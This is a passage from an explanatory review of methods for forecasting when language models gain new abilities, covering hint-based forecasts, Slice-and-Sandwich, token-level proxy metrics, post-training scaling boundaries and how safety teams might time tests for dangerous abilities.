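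Across several model families and three tests, the median forecast error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The standard curve can be very inaccurate when it is fitted to very little data. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but the true score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

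Random seeds also affect forecast accuracy. The Delphi forecasts used several runs at most compute budgets, and their error averaged 3.3 points over nine choices of how many small models to include. With only the originally released run at each budget, the average error was 10.2 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that single runs are a poor basis for forecasts, though it doesn't show whether runs with different seeds differed in loss or in ability at the same loss.

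Hints are the most promising method so far, but van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main results any family in which every model scored zero on the original test, because they considered prediction trivial there. Those families would show how often the method predicts an ability that doesn't arrive, which matters to anyone who wants a warning. Delphi is also the only one of the five families designed as a scaling ladder with a single data recipe. The method also requires worked solutions, which may not exist for the abilities that are hardest to anticipate.

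### Finer measurements of failing models

Other methods leave the task unchanged and look for improvement that doesn't show in the overall score. Wu and Lo found opposite trends on easy and hard questions, and they based a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, on this finding. They divide a test's questions into three groups by difficulty. Using only models below the threshold, they fit one polynomial to the trend on the easy questions and another to the trend on the hard ones. They average the two curves to get a forecast on their continuous metric, then use a linear function to convert it into accuracy.

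On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. On the arithmetic test, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration that Slice-and-Sandwich captured. These results are encouraging because the average score on these tests shows little sign of a coming rise.

However, the experiment uses information that a forecaster would not have in practice. Wu and Lo identified each threshold by hand from the full results, including those of the larger models, and then fitted their curves to everything below it. Someone without the larger models would not know how close the current ones were to the threshold. Wu and Lo also chose the degrees of their polynomials to match the shapes they had already observed. The polynomial for the easy questions has degree five, and such curves can turn sharply outside the data. On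 MMLU, the easy-question curve was too high and the hard-question curve too low, so the average was accurate partly because these errors cancelled.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* bases its forecasts on worked solutions instead. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the steps of a correct solution. The researchers therefore run an expert's solution through the model and record, at each token, how highly the model ranked the expert's token, how uncertain its prediction was, and similar quantities. Weighting the tokens in different ways, such as by rarity, produces 80 possible proxy metrics from a single pass.

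The researchers tested forecasting on the training run of OLMo-3-7B. They chose a proxy metric for each of ten multiple-choice tests, fitted its relation to accuracy on checkpoints up to step 80,000, and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The proxies gave better predictions than loss on seven of the ten tests, but on ARC-Easy the loss curve was almost exactly right and the proxy was off by 5 points.

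This supports replacing average loss with a measure closer to the task, but it comes from a single run and doesn't show whether proxies can predict a threshold. On harder tests of mathematics, science and programming, the researchers showed only that the proxy follows a smooth curve, which they extrapolated to about four times the compute. They did not use the proxy to predict accuracy on those tests. Like a smooth task loss, a smooth proxy can forecast an ability only if forecasters know the value at which correct answers begin.

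### Forecasts for models after post-training

The models that people use have gone through post-training, which includes instruction tuning and often reinforcement learning. A threshold measured on a pretrained model may therefore be different for the finished model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how pretrained and post-trained models are related in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using results from about 7,000 open models and checkpoints released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed.

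The pretrained models were already close to this boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on difficult mathematics problems and on following instructions. A forecast from pretraining alone could therefore be nearly right about exam knowledge and much too low about mathematics.

The boundary also moved over time in mathematics. On four of the six tests, a curve fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's, with the share of models below it within about 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, later models exceeded the earlier boundary more often than expected, because better post-training, better data or both had raised the performance developers could get from the same amount of pretraining compute. An ability can therefore appear without new pretraining, and a forecast based on loss would miss it.

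Pretraining compute is still useful for estimating the upper limit of a model's performance. The best scores of post-trained models rose with pretraining compute much more consistently than the scores of pretrained models did, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its raw performance. However, they measured compute rather than loss, and their upper limit describes what the most successful developers achieved, not what a typical model can do.

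The work on proxy metrics gives more direct evidence about loss. It compared 18 post-trained reasoning models from six families on tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Loss on web text ranked the models poorly, with an average correlation of 0.36 with their scores. A combination of proxy metrics reached 0.81 on tests not used to choose it. The comparison puts loss at a disadvantage, since the models differed in training data and post-training may change how well a model predicts web pages. But outsiders have to compare current models under those conditions.

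Pretraining loss and ability should be more closely related within one model family. Caution is still warranted, because in the experiments with mixture-of-experts models, the model with the lowest pretraining loss was not always the best at mathematics after reinforcement learning.

Tool use and long tasks also make forecasting harder. An agent that writes programs, runs them and corrects its mistakes needs many skills at once, and Snell and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a single task may reveal less about such abilities. Most of the forecasting methods above were developed on questions that a model answers in one response, so their error rates can't be assumed to apply to agents.

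### Uses in safety planning

Snell and colleagues and van Adrichem and colleagues both hope to help safety teams anticipate dangerous abilities, such as deception or writing malware. For that purpose, a forecast that is too late is usually worse than one that is too early, which changes how a developer should use a loss threshold.

Suppose the threshold for an ability averages 2.2 nats across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A developer who starts testing at a loss of 2.2 will be too late in half of all runs. Starting at 2.3 would be early enough in about 98%. By the Hoffmann formula, a model reaches 2.3 with less than a third of the compute needed for 2.2, so testing would have to start early in the run. The tests would also need to include some fine-tuning or hints, since a model can have most of an ability before the ability shows in its responses to plain prompts.

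Developers can use pretraining loss to decide when to test for an ability, but they still have to run the tests. Loss suits this purpose because developers already record it throughout training. The method works only for abilities whose thresholds are known from earlier models, and only while the data and training recipe stay the same.

For abilities that no model has shown, hints seem more useful than loss. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt at a long task and letting a weaker model finish it. This could also save money, since a rare success might take many attempts to observe, and they estimate that one attempt by a leading model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000. They have not yet tried hints on agents or on safety tests.
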